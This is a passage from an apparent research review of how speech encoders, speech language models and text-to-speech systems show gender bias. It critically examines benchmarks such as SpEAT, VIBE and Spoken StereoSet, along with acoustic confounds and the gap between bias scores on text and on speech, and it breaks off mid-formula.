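The best-known gender results from WEAT concern careers, mathematics and science, whereas SpEAT tests associations with emotional tone. In one set of text vectors, *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found male names closer to work and female names closer to family, but no clear difference between them in positive or negative sentiment. A SpEAT score showing that an encoder places women's voices closer to cheerful speech therefore neither confirms nor contradicts a text result about careers.

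"Favours" is also misleading if it suggests that women benefit. Slaughter and colleagues mention mental health diagnosis as a possible use of emotion recognition. A system that rates women's voices as more positive than they are could fail to detect their distress.

### The acoustic objection

A simpler explanation for the gender result is that women's voices and happy voices share some acoustic features. *Good vibrations* (Kamiloğlu, Fischer and Sauter, 2020) reviewed 108 studies of positive emotions in the voice and found that happy voices generally have high, variable pitch and high first and second formants. Women's voices also have higher pitch and formants than men's on average.

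Balancing the actors doesn't solve this problem. If every clip's vector has length 1, the top of the fraction in d is a dot product:

(x̄ − ȳ) · (ā − b̄)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the average vectors of the female and male speakers, and ā and b̄ are those of the positive and negative clips. Because the actors are balanced, ā − b̄ reflects how the same people change their voices. But if they raise their pitch in pleasant speech, ā − b̄ points partly in the direction that separates women from men.

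Suppose the two differences are both nonzero in only one coordinate, which tracks pitch. This coordinate is 0.3 higher for women than for men and 0.1 higher for positive than for negative clips, so the dot product of the differences is 0.03. If the speakers' associations have a standard deviation of 0.03, d is 1, a large effect by the usual convention. The encoder could produce this effect by representing pitch, without having learned anything about women.

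Speech encoders represent pitch, and pitch affects the cosines between their vectors. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) predicted pitch from the lowest layers of two encoders, accounting for 92 per cent of its variation with wav2vec 2.0 and 89 per cent with HuBERT. In *SITA* (2026), a study of speech encoders for tonal languages, shifting only a recording's pitch lowered the cosine between its vector and the original's, and larger shifts lowered it further.

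However, happy and female voices overlap only partly. *Effects of mild-to-moderate sensorineural hearing loss and signal amplification* compared emotional sentences with each speaker's neutral voice. Pitch was 7.2 standard deviations higher in happy sentences, but 5.0 higher in angry ones and 4.0 higher in sad ones. The pitch difference between SpEAT's positive and negative clips may therefore be modest. Higher pitch also doesn't reliably make speech sound more pleasant. According to *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023), raising the pitch changed listeners' valence ratings for only 7 per cent of utterances, and it lowered them on average. If an encoder's score does come from pitch, it could have the same direction as the human result for a different reason.

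Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models*, came closest to testing the objection. They applied SpEAT both to encoders and to classical sound features, which a fixed formula computes without any training. These are some of their gender scores:

| Source of the vectors | d |
|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, small | 0.07 |
| wav2vec 2.0, base | 1.21 |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 0.58 |
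| HuBERT, small | 0.54 |
| HuBERT, base | 1.04 |
| MelHuBERT, base | 0.92 |
| MFCC (a summary of the spectrum's broad shape) | 0.50 |
| Spectrogram | 0.17 |
| Mel spectrogram | 0.03 |

Lin, Lin and colleagues conclude that encoders amplify social bias compared with classical features, and the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) repeats this. Most encoders did score higher, but MFCCs reached 0.50 even though they come from a fixed formula that can't have learned a stereotype. MelHuBERT models with random weights can't have learned one either, yet they had much larger SpEAT scores than the other untrained encoders. Acoustics alone can evidently produce a sizeable score. Training may add a real association between women and cheerfulness, or it may only make the vectors represent pitch and formants more clearly.

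The same ambiguity affects attempts to lower the score. Removing some of the units inside each layer of wav2vec 2.0 reduced its gender score, but also raised its error rate at recognising speech sounds, from 5.7 to 17.3 per cent in the most heavily pruned version. The lower score could therefore reflect lost acoustic detail instead of a weaker stereotype.

It is also unclear how well cosines between speech vectors capture emotion. In *The False Resonance* (2026), Tsai, Lin and colleagues compared a reference clip with two others that contained the same words. One had the same emotion but a different speaker, and the other the same speaker but a different emotion. On one dataset, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 placed the clip with the matching emotion closer only 31 to 32 per cent of the time, well below the 50 per cent expected by chance. When all three clips had the same speaker and words, both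 encoders were right about 71 per cent of the time on a second dataset but performed near chance on the first. SpEAT, however, reduces the influence of individual voices by averaging over many clips from a balanced set of actors. The results for these two encoders come only from the last layer, and the study did not compare genders. It therefore casts doubt on the cosines but does not show that SpEAT's gender result is wrong.

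Comparing the size of d between encoders is even riskier. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) applied a correction that subtracts the average vector and equalises the variation in every direction. After the correction, more than 30 per cent of WEAT results across seven text models gained or lost statistical significance. They did not test speech encoders, but SpEAT also relies on cosine similarity.

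A direct test of the acoustic objection would shift the pitch and formants of the female and male recordings into the same range, then recalculate d. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* manipulated pitch in this way to study the answers of speech language models, but no published study appears to have done so for SpEAT. A simpler check would use the existing recordings to see whether the higher-pitched speakers among the 60 women lie closer to the positive clips than the lower-pitched ones do.

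## Measuring how models respond to a voice and which voice they choose

Cosines between speech vectors are hard to interpret, so other researchers test how models behave. For models that take speech as input, they keep the words the same, change the voice and compare the answers. For models that produce speech, they hold the text constant and record which voice the model produces.

### VIBE and total variation distance

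In VIBE, the 2026 test by Lin and colleagues in which 91 actors read the same sentences, the model receives each clip with one of five written prompts:

- **Advice:** suggest three hobbies the speaker might enjoy.
- **Story:** write a story for the speaker about an imaginary person, including the person's job, education and personality.
- **Shopping:** profile the speaker as a customer in a luxury shop.
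- **Casting:** judge the speaker's star power and romantic appeal.
- **Candidate review:** assess the speaker's competence and suitable pay.

Lin and colleagues chose open-ended tasks because users don't give a model a list of answers to choose from. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) found that changing the answer format can reverse rankings in tests of text models, and *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?* (2025) found that forced-choice results for speech models don't transfer reliably.

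A second language model reduces each answer to attributes, such as "nurse" for the occupation. A human annotator agreed with 97.2 per cent of a sample of 2,280 extracted attributes. For each attribute, Lin and colleagues then compare the answers to women and men with total variation distance. With two groups, their score is

score = 100 × ½ Σ |P_F(v) − P_M(v)|, summed over the values v

Here P_F(v) and P_M(v) are the shares of answers to female and male voices that contain the value v. Suppose a model recommends yoga to 70 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men, and hiking to the rest. The shares for yoga and for hiking each differ by 0.3, so the score is 100 × ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 30. This means that 30 per cent of the answers to one group would have to change for the two groups' shares to match.

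The score can't be negative, so chance differences push it above zero even if the voice has no effect. Lin and colleagues therefore compared each score with those from 10,000 shuffles of the actors' gender labels. They tested 12 models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer except possibly Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose size is not public. These are some of the results:

| Model | Advice | Story | Shopping | Casting | Candidate review |
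|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 45.9 | 19.4 | 28.8 | 22.2 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.6 | 38.0 | 21.7 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.2 | 7.2 | 14.6 | 11.5 | 1.2 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini-Base | 19.3 | 6.4 | 8.1 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 7.7 | 19.7 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 6.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Mean of all 12 | 14.0 | 12.1 | 10.6 | 6.1 | 1.9 |

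The voice made a significant difference in 53 of the 60 combinations of model and task, and all seven exceptions were candidate reviews. The highest score, 45.9, means that the two distributions overlap by about 54 per cent, although Lin and colleagues describe them as barely overlapping.

A single overall score would hide much of the variation between tasks. Phi-4 and Step-Audio-2-mini-Base have similar averages across the five tasks, 7.7 and 8.3. But Phi-4's stories depend heavily on the speaker's gender and its advice much less, while the reverse is true of Step-Audio. A developer choosing between them would need the scores for the intended task.

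Low bias scores also need careful interpretation. In candidate reviews, most models gave nearly everyone a medium competence rating and average pay. The clips contained neutral sentences instead of real interview answers, so the models had little to assess. The result doesn't show that they would treat women and men equally in a real interview. The gap in scores between tasks may also arise partly because hobbies can take many more values than pay levels, which leaves more room for chance differences.

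Like direct bias, total variation distance has no sign, so the direction of the bias has to come from the answers themselves. DeSTA2.5-Audio tended to recommend cooking and yoga to women, and hiking and martial arts to men. Its stories more often featured nurses and waitresses for women, and mechanics and jazz musicians for men. The story prompt required the model to state the character's gender, so the model may have matched that gender to the listener's and then chosen a stereotypical job for the character.

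### Spoken StereoSet and its revision

*Spoken Stereoset* (2024) adapts its forced-choice items from older text benchmarks, rewriting them in the first person to remove written clues to the speaker's gender. In one item, the speaker says "We were seated at the bar." The model chooses among a continuation about whiskey and politics, one about Cosmopolitans and fashion, and an irrelevant one. The continuation about Cosmopolitans counts as stereotypical if the speaker is a woman and anti-stereotypical if the speaker is a man.

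The gender part has 2,847 items in six synthetic voices. The bias score is the percentage of relevant choices that are stereotypical, so 50 is balanced. Four models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 48.7 and 52.3, and the developers concluded that the models showed minimal gender bias.

In *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (October 2026), Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues reviewed the 489 different gender contexts and kept only 242. They removed, for example, items in which one continuation involved violence or the two continuations weren't true counterparts for women and men. They presented the remaining items in every answer order. They also reported separate scores for female and male voices, because opposite tendencies could cancel out in a combined score.

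Separate scores reveal a model's default preference, but the combined score is better for isolating the effect of the voice. Let f_F and f_M be the shares of feminine continuations that a model chooses for female and male voices. If the items are symmetrical and the voices balanced, the combined share of stereotypical choices is

½ [f_F + (1 − f_M)] = ½ + ½ (f_F − f_M)

A model that chooses the feminine continuation 60 per cent of the time, whether the voice is a woman's or a man's, scores 60 for women, 40 for men and 50 overall. The overall score correctly shows that the voice makes no difference.

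Qwen3-Omni comes close to this case. It chose the stereotypical continuation for 61.3 per cent of female voices and the anti-stereotypical one for 61.1 per cent of male voices, so it chose feminine continuations almost equally often for both. Yet it received balance scores of only 73 and 74 out of 100. Across the eight models that Ambilduke and colleagues tested, feminine continuations were on average only 2 percentage points more common for female voices than for male ones. The difference rose to about 9 points when the prompt also stated the speaker's gender in writing.

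Ambilduke and colleagues report stereotypical behaviour towards female speakers, but most of it is a general preference for feminine continuations. Their analysis supports this, because they trace most of the behaviour to the underlying text models. They also warn that balanced answers may show only that a model makes little use of the speaker's voice.

### When the user asks for a personal answer

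The same study tested whether models use the speaker's voice when they should. One set of prompts asked for an answer tailored to the speaker and gave two options that differed by gender, such as a men's and a women's watch. Another set covered everyday health questions whose answers differ between women and men.

On average, the models chose the matching option for 76 per cent of female voices but only 39 per cent of male ones, when guessing would give 50. They tended to choose the women's option regardless of the speaker's gender. When the prompt stated the speaker's gender, accuracy rose to about 99 per cent for female voices and 94 per cent for male ones.

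Most of the models could identify the speaker's gender when asked directly, so recognition wasn't the main obstacle. Voxtral was an exception, correctly identifying only about 11 per cent of male voices. Models that stereotyped less also tended to personalise less, which suggests that some of them were simply less responsive to the speaker.

### Continuing what a speaker has said

Many speech-to-speech models answer in one fixed voice, so a test of whether the voice becomes more feminine for stereotypically feminine topics would find no change, even if the model had strong stereotypes. Liu and colleagues ran this test on five such models and found no reliable change. For the three open models, the design guaranteed that result. Models that imitate a speaker or choose a voice themselves are better suited to this test.

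In speech continuation, a model is given a few seconds of speech and continues it in the same voice. *Speak Your Mind* (2025) gave 149 contexts from Spoken StereoSet and 150 neutral sentence openings to SpeechGPT, VAE-GSLM and two versions of SpiritLM. The researchers also made breathy and creaky versions of each voice. They transcribed the continuations, and a language model that wasn't told the speaker's gender rated them from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency of sentiment, the speaker's agency and two other qualities.

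Only VAE-GSLM showed significant gender differences, in coherence, sentiment and agency. It was also the only model that reproduced different speakers reasonably well. SpeechGPT always answered in the same female voice, and the basic SpiritLM always answered in the same male voice. The researchers suggest that gender effects appear once a model is coherent enough, but the basic SpiritLM was generally more coherent than VAE-GSLM and showed no such effects. The ability to reproduce a voice is a more plausible explanation, although the evidence for it comes from a single model.

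The difference in agency is hard to interpret because coherence also differed by gender. A rambling continuation may make its speaker sound less capable even if it contains no stereotype. VAE-GSLM produced speech for only 53 per cent of the prompts, and the comparison used the 635 prompts that every model continued.

The continuations also tended to lose the breathiness or creak of the original voice, and overall this effect was stronger for female voices. The researchers see this as a bias in the models about how women sound. But some of the change may come from poor imitation, since the two models they compared behaved differently with creaky voices, and the expressive SpiritLM tended to replace the speaker's voice with a feminine voice of its own.

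### Which voice Bark chooses

Bark, a text-to-speech model, chooses a voice if the user doesn't specify one. Puhach, Payberah and Székely (2025), in *Who Gets the Mic?*, gave it sentences about 26 professions and 60 words with gendered associations, such as "tutu" and "macho". They ran each sentence ten times and labeled each voice as female or male using a classifier, backed by listening checks.

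As a check, the researchers added names to the profession sentences. Bark usually matched the voice to the name, with precision and recall between 0.80 and 0.89, so it could use gender information in the text. Without names, about 60 per cent of the voices were female for both stereotypically female and stereotypically male professions. The gendered words showed a modest difference, with female voices averaging 65 per cent for feminine words and 50 per cent for masculine ones (p = 0.007).

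The null result for professions may be due to the sentences used, such as "I work as a developer. I argued with the designer". They were adapted from sentences that pair a stereotypically male job with a stereotypically female one, so the second job could offset the first.

Ten recordings are also too few to judge a single profession. Puhach and colleagues counted a profession as leaning one way if at least seven of its ten voices had the same gender. If Bark were equally likely to use a male or female voice, this would happen by chance about 34 per cent of the time, or for about nine of the 26 professions, which is the number they found. Seven of the nine leaned the same way in a second run, including "mechanic" towards male voices and "CEO" towards female ones. If Bark used female voices 60 per cent of the time for every profession, about four professions would be expected to lean the same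 way in both runs by chance.

### Describing the speaker in words

Instruction-driven text-to-speech lets users describe the voice they want in ordinary language. In *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models*, Kuan and Lee (2025) gave four versions of Parler-TTS descriptions such as "Act like a nurse" for 109 occupations. Each version produced 500 clips per occupation, all with neutral spoken text.

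The models favoured one gender even when the prompt named no occupation, so Kuan and Lee compared the results with three controls: an empty description, a general one such as "Act like a person", and an unrelated sentence. In all four models, "nurse" and "midwife" produced more female voices than every control. "Carpenter" produced more male voices than every control in three models, but in the fourth the difference was significant against only one control. In one model, "paralegal" produced significantly more female voices than the empty description but not than the unrelated sentence, so the result can depend on which neutral prompt is used as the baseline.

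Adding a phrase about diversity reduced the bias in some cases but strengthened or reversed it in others. Stating that the person in the occupation could be male or female often changed a male lean into a female one.

Real descriptions usually contain more than an occupation, so an audit that tests occupations alone can miss cases where other words reverse the gender of the voice. In *The Binding Effect*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 careers, 40 personality words and two levels of social status, first separately and then in selected combinations. In PromptTTS++, "nurse" alone produced a female voice 99 per cent of the time. Adding "high-status" and "reckless" reduced this to 17 per cent.

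To measure whether two cues do more or less together than separately, they convert the probability P of a female voice into log-odds, L = ln[P/(1 − P)], and calculate

I(w₁, w₂) = L(w₁, w₂) − [L(w₁) + L(w₂)]

Suppose one word gives a female voice 90 per cent of the time and another gives one 30 per cent of the time. Their log-odds are 2.20 and −0.85, which add up to 1.35, or a probability of 79 per cent. If the two words together give a female voice 50 per cent of the time, their combined log-odds are 0 and the interaction is −1.35.

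This formula assumes that a model without any cue would choose female voices half the time. If the default is instead 70 per cent and neither word has any effect, each word has log-odds of 0.85 and so does the combination. The formula then gives 0.85 − 1.70 = −0.85, an interaction that doesn't exist. Some of the large negative values for Parler-TTS, which strongly favours female voices, may come from this error. Subtracting the log-odds of a control description, like those Kuan and Lee used, would correct for the default. The fall from 99 to 17 per cent doesn't depend on the formula.

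The effect of status also varied between models. In PromptTTS++, the high-status description alone never produced a female voice. In VoxInstruct, it produced one 72 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the low-status description.

The researchers attribute much of the bias to the text encoders that interpret the descriptions. To support this, they compare the encoders' word vectors using a method like WEAT. The explanation fits PromptTTS++, whose encoder places female-leaning careers closer to female words. But in Parler-TTS's encoder, male-leaning careers are more strongly associated with female words, so the explanation doesn't hold for every system.

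### Whether a model should ignore the voice

VIBE assumes that answers to the same words should not vary systematically with the speaker's gender when gender is irrelevant to the request. Deciding when gender is irrelevant is difficult. For example, DeSTA2.5-Audio sent male customers to menswear and wrote stories about nurses for female speakers. Total variation distance counts both as bias, although many male customers would find the menswear suggestion useful.

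Ambilduke and colleagues propose that a model should adapt to a speaker's demographic traits only on request. They point out that ParaS2S, another speech benchmark, rewards answers tailored to gender even without a request, so the same behaviour can raise a model's score on one benchmark and lower it on the other. Their rule protects users from unwanted guesses, but a guess made on request can still be wrong. They acknowledge that the answers to their health questions depend on biological sex, which a voice doesn't establish. A model could ask the user instead.

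A model that ignores the voice can still stereotype, because it may infer gender from the topic. Liu and colleagues paired male and female voices with stereotypically masculine, neutral and feminine passages in English, Spanish and Mandarin, and asked models for the speaker's gender. Answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio contradicted the gender of the voice 2 per cent of the time when voice and topic agreed, but 90 per cent when they clashed.

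Kimi-Audio followed the voice in every English and Spanish clip where voice and content clashed, so the researchers go too far when they conclude that every model follows the content and not the voice. The study also used only one voice per gender in each language. But the topic influenced all five models to some degree, and giving the voice more weight would have reduced the errors here.

Al Ali and colleagues tested both approaches by retraining models. They used a log odds ratio, where 0 means no association, to measure how strongly a model matched stereotypical words to the speaker's gender. Removing gender information from the speech encoder lowered this ratio from 0.40 to 0.10 in Qwen2-Audio and from 0.24 to 0.10 in Qwen3-Omni. However, Qwen2-Audio then used the wrong pronoun for speakers more often, while Qwen3-Omni tended to avoid pronouns.

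Al Ali and colleagues then trained versions that should recognise gender but use it only when asked, much as Ambilduke and colleagues recommend. Qwen2-Audio's score fell to 0.23, but the best version of Qwen3-Omni scored 0.22, barely below the original, and more than four-fifths of its saved versions were more biased than the original. Al Ali and colleagues blame the training data, which rewarded short, confident answers and sometimes stereotypes. In one example, the approved answer attributed the "nurturing and gentle tone" of a speaker's message to her female gender.

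## Why a bias score from text does not carry over to speech

A model with a low bias score on a text test may still respond differently to women's and men's voices. The model may use the gender cues in the text differently from those in a voice, the test may require a different kind of answer from the one users get, or the test may be unable to detect the bias.

### A name and a voice are different cues

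Text tests usually signal gender with a word, such as a first name or a pronoun. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann and colleagues compared first names with voices. They tested eight speech language models current in November 2025 on 1,370 clips of everyday speech (970 human recordings and 400 synthetic). Every clip of a man had a counterpart in which a woman with the same accent said the same words.

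After each clip, the model chose which of two terms better described the speaker. Twelve pairs were occupations in the same field, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant", and twelve were adjectives, such as "logical" and "emotional". One term in each pair was stereotypically male and the other stereotypically female. With three wordings of the question, each model made 49,320 choices about occupations and as many about adjectives. The score is a log odds ratio:

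LOR = ln [(M_m × F_f) / (F_m × M_f)]

M_m and F_m are the number of times the model chose male and female terms for men, and M_f and F_f are the same counts for women. If a model chooses the male term for 60 of 100 men and the female term for 55 of 100 women, the score is ln[(60 × 55)/(40 × 45)] = 0.61. If it chooses the female term 70 per cent of the time for both men and women, the score is 0, because the speaker's gender makes no difference.

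For the text condition, the researchers replaced each clip with a transcript introduced by a popular American first name, in the form "Mary says:". They report both scores for four models:

| Model | Occupations, voice | Occupations, text | Adjectives, voice | Adjectives, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
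| GPT-4o-audio | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

If the effect is equally strong for women and men, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores correspond to choosing the stereotypical occupation about 58 per cent of the time when given a voice and 53 per cent when given a name. The confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat all the choices as independent, although each clip contributed 36. But dependence between choices is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.40 between the scores on its own.

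GPT-4o-audio is the exception, with the highest text score for occupations and the lowest voice score. A developer who used text scores to pick the least biased of these four models for a voice service would therefore reject the one with the lowest voice score. When Holtermann and colleagues asked the model for the speaker's gender, it consistently declined to answer, which they attribute to a safeguard. The safeguard may also limit how much the speaker's voice affects the model's other answers, without limiting the effect of names.

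The researchers conclude that voice systematically increases discrimination, by an average of 0.14 for adjectives and 0.11 for occupations, although their own scores give 0.11 for adjectives and 0.14 for occupations. However, the comparison includes only the four models with the highest voice scores for occupations. The other four scored at most 0.08 with voices, and a model that barely responds to voices could easily show more bias with names. The average increase therefore describes models that respond to voices, not speech models in general.

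### Recognising gender and using it

A model can't stereotype a speaker by voice unless its answers depend on something in the sound. Holtermann and colleagues found that models that often misidentified the speaker's gender, such as LLaMA-Omni (36 per cent accuracy) and Voxtral (54 per cent), had bias scores near zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 99 per cent of the time and had the highest bias score. The comparison covers only seven models (GPT-4o-audio is excluded), and those that recognise gender well also tend to be larger and more capable in other ways.

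Retraining a single model gives stronger evidence. When Al Ali and colleagues retrained models to remove gender information from their speech encoders, the log odds ratio fell sharply in both Qwen models. It fell only from 0.25 to 0.18 in Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, which fits the finding that this model could still identify many speakers' gender afterward.

Their starting score for Qwen2-Audio was 0.40, higher than either of Holtermann and colleagues' voice scores for the model. They used the same 970 human recordings as Holtermann and colleagues but left out the synthetic clips. This may explain the difference, although other details of the set-up could also have differed.

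To find out which part of the sound matters, Holtermann and colleagues sorted the clips into eight groups by pitch. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the female occupation for 50 per cent of the clips in the lowest group and 68 per cent in the highest. All eight models chose it more often for the highest group than for the lowest, including three whose log odds ratios were not significantly different from zero. Unlike the original pairs, the pitch groups may contain different sentences, so some of the difference could come from the words.

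The researchers then lowered the pitch of the highest group in steps, from a median of 219 hertz to 99 hertz. The words and speakers stayed the same, but the share of female adjectives fell gradually in every model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share was 61 per cent in the original recordings and 47 per cent after the shift, the same as for naturally low voices. This is good evidence that the sound of the voices caused the difference in answers.

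The result is weaker evidence about pitch itself, because the software shifted all the frequencies in the recording, including the formants. The match with low voices was also close partly because the researchers reported whichever step matched best. Processing the audio had its own effect. For the lowest voices, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose female adjectives 25 per cent of the time with the original recordings but 34 per cent after a shift too small to hear. That change is larger than the original 8-point gap between the lowest and highest voices. The researchers therefore applied the tiny shift to the comparison clips as well, a precaution that any study of altered voices needs.

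### Whether speech itself adds bias

Replacing "Mary says:" with a woman's voice changes both the modality, from text to speech, and the gender cue. A name appears once, in a few letters, whereas a voice is present throughout the clip. Names also suggest age and ethnicity, and developers may have trained their models not to stereotype people by name. The higher voice scores could therefore come from the strength of the cue, from the change to speech, or from both.

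Separating these explanations requires giving models the same gender cue in speech and text. Ambilduke and colleagues came close to this with eight speech models. They presented each item as speech or as a transcript, and either stated the speaker's gender in the prompt or left it out. When the prompt stated the gender, most models chose slightly more stereotypical continuations with the transcript than with the speech. For the exceptions, the difference was at most 1.1 percentage points. Speech therefore did not generally add bias when the cues were equally explicit.

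When the speaker's gender wasn't stated, replacing the transcript with speech raised the share of stereotypical choices by an average of 2.1 points for women and lowered it by 1.4 points for men. Since the stereotypical choice for a man is the masculine one, both changes mean more feminine continuations. Most of the effect was therefore a small shift that didn't depend on the speaker's gender.

These results undermine the claim that speech itself amplifies bias. They don't refute Holtermann and colleagues, because only one model, Voxtral, was in both studies, and continuing a person's story is a different task from describing the person. The original comparison shows that four models responded differently to voices than to names.

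Switching to speech can also change a model's answers for everyone. Tam and Chen (2025), in *MedVoiceBias*, gave six models 170 clinical cases as text, as synthetic speech and as automatic transcripts of that speech, and asked whether the patient needed surgery. These are the percentages of cases in which three of the models recommended it:

| Model | Text | Transcript of the speech | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
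| GPT-4o mini | 26.5 | 19.4 | 5.3 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 53.9 | 26.5 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 97.6 | 14.8 | 75.3 |

The gender gaps were much smaller. The largest was in DeSTA2.5-Audio, which recommended surgery for 93.5 per cent of male voices and 83.7 per cent of female ones. When the models first had to work out a diagnosis, no gender gap was significant.

The drop in GPT-4o mini affects male and female voices alike, so it is not evidence for Tam and Chen's explanation that characteristics of the voice cause it. Using transcripts, which contain no voice, also changed the rates considerably, although only about 6 per cent of their words were wrong. These models may simply be unstable on this question.

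Gender gaps measured in percentage points are hard to compare when the overall recommendation rate differs between text and speech. Suppose that being male multiplies the odds of a recommendation by 1.5 in both. If the rate for women in text is 26.5 per cent, the rate for men is 35.1 per cent, a gap of 8.6 points. If the rate for women in speech is 5.3 per cent, the rate for men is 7.7 per cent, a gap of 2.4 points. The speech test would look much fairer even though gender has the same effect on the odds. The log odds ratio would be the same in both tests, which is a good reason to prefer it for comparing text and speech.

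### A good score on one format

Text benchmarks are often forced-choice tests, whereas people who talk to an assistant usually want a longer spoken or written answer. In *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely tested whether behaviour on a forced-choice test carries over to other tests for speech. They trained Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni and the older LTU-AS to choose either stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or neutral answers. The training changed the language model but not the speech encoder, so the language model received the same information about the voice as before.

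The study used two forced-choice tests. In Spoken StereoSet, the model continues what a speaker has said. In SAGE, a new test, a voice says something like "I am going to be late", and a written question asks whether the nurse or the doctor was late. After training on one of the tests, Qwen2-Audio gave the intended answer on 99 to 100 per cent of new examples from that same test, and the other two models showed a similar trend.

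The results on the other test were much less consistent. This table shows the percentage of anti-stereotypical answers on SAGE before and after the models learned to give anti-stereotypical answers on Spoken StereoSet:

| Model | Female voices, before | Female voices, after | Male voices, before | Male voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 23 | 25 | 27 | 53 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 17 | 30 | 28 | 35 |
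| LTU-AS | 37 | 30 | 47 | 28 |

LTU-AS moved in the wrong direction. Qwen2-Audio improved for male voices, but its result for female voices changed by only one answer in 60. Training towards stereotypes carried over better in Qwen2-Audio, raising the share of stereotypical answers on SAGE from 68 to 87 per cent for female voices and from 62 to 87 per cent for male voices. In LLaMA-Omni, the same training lowered the share for female voices from 70 to 57 per cent.

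The SAGE results come from 120 questions read by only two female and two male voices, 30 questions each, so some of the differences may reflect individual speakers. Spoken StereoSet conveys the speaker's gender only through the voice, while the published SAGE example has "he" in the written question. A model can therefore learn to respond to the voice in Spoken StereoSet and rely on the pronoun in SAGE.

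Training LLaMA-Omni to answer "can't be determined" on SAGE also led it to reject all three continuations in Spoken StereoSet more than 70 per cent of the time, usually by inventing a fourth option, "None of the above". The model had learned to avoid choosing, which could look like fairness in a test that counts only stereotypical answers.

The researchers tested longer answers with four tasks: advice for a distressed worker, career advice, a decision about a promotion and a bedtime story. A language model that didn't know the speaker's gender rated each answer from 1 to 5 on three qualities, such as how strongly the answer endorsed the speaker as a leader. Anti-stereotypical training changed some ratings as intended, left others unchanged and changed some in unintended ways. Even after this training, the models sometimes suggested nursing to women and administrative or leadership roles in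 health care to men.

There were only 80 prompts, one for each combination of 20 voices and four tasks, so each comparison of women and men within a task involved ten answers per gender. A sample that small can miss a moderate effect. Three people who checked 60 answers agreed with the automatic ratings 86 per cent of the time and with one another 75 per cent.

Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues conclude that forced-choice tests poorly predict a model's longer answers. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that training can give a model a near-perfect score without reliably changing its behaviour elsewhere. Scores from models that haven't trained on the test might still predict behaviour, but Lum and colleagues' results for text give reason to doubt this. They found no reliable relationship between results on short tests and realistic tasks, even without such training.

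### A test that cannot fail

A score near zero is informative only if a biased model would have scored differently. Liu and colleagues paired male and female voices with masculine, neutral and feminine topics, in an experiment that includes one test that can detect bias and one that mostly can't. None of the experiment's 90 first-person passages mentions the speaker's gender.

In one part, five models repeated or reworded the passages aloud, and the researchers measured whether a feminine topic made the output voice more feminine. The measure combined pitch, formants and the scores of two gender classifiers. When topic and voice conflicted, the average change from neutral passages was −0.018 on a standardised scale, with a margin of 0.020, so there was no sign of a shift.

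The three open models have a fixed output voice, so they could not have failed this test. The other two, from OpenAI and Google, generate their voice, so it could have changed. Four of their 44 comparisons were significant, when about two would be expected by chance. The four effects were not all in the same direction.

In another part, the models heard the same clips and said whether the speaker sounded like a man or a woman. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, measured against the voice's intended gender. The last column shows how much the odds of the answer "female" rose with each step from a masculine to a neutral to a feminine topic:

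| Model | Topic and voice agree | Neutral topic | Conflict, English | Conflict, Spanish | Conflict, Mandarin | Odds ratio per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 2 | 29 | 100 | 85 | 83 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 0 | 3 | 20 | 55 | 50 | 24.3 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36 | 48 | 55 | 44 | 75 | 1.7 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 3.3 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 3 | 27 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 3.4 |

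GPT-4o-audio had the highest overall error rate of the five models on conflicting clips, at 90 per cent, so its rate should not be taken as typical of speech models. But all five gave significantly more "female" answers as the topic became more feminine, and the test of the output voice did not show this pattern.

The effect also appeared in a more ordinary task, writing a one-sentence summary that referred to the speaker as "he" or "she". GPT-4o-audio used "she" for 8 per cent of masculine passages, 22 per cent of neutral ones and 52 per cent of feminine ones. When the models reworded a passage in the first person, they almost never used a gendered pronoun, so a test based on that task would also have missed the problem.

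A speech test can also miss a bias when the model makes little use of the voice. In tests of age bias by Ambilduke and colleagues, Voxtral recognised only 13 per cent of elderly speakers as elderly and chose stereotypical continuations for them 49 per cent of the time, which looks balanced. When the prompt stated the speaker's age, the figure rose to 76 per cent. Qwen3-Omni recognised 88 per cent of elderly speakers, but its stereotypical choices also rose, from 53 to 85 per cent, when the prompt stated their age. Both models had the stereotype, and poor recognition can't explain why it hardly showed in Qwen3-Omni's voice test.

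### When the words compete with the voice

The two main experiments seem to conflict largely because their clips differed in content. Holtermann and colleagues used everyday speech with little connection to gender, so the voice was the main cue, and they found that it changes which occupation a model assigns. Liu and colleagues deliberately used topics with strong stereotypes and found that the topic can override the voice.

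A simple calculation shows how both results can come from the same mechanism. Suppose the log-odds that a model answers "female" are

L = a·v + b·c

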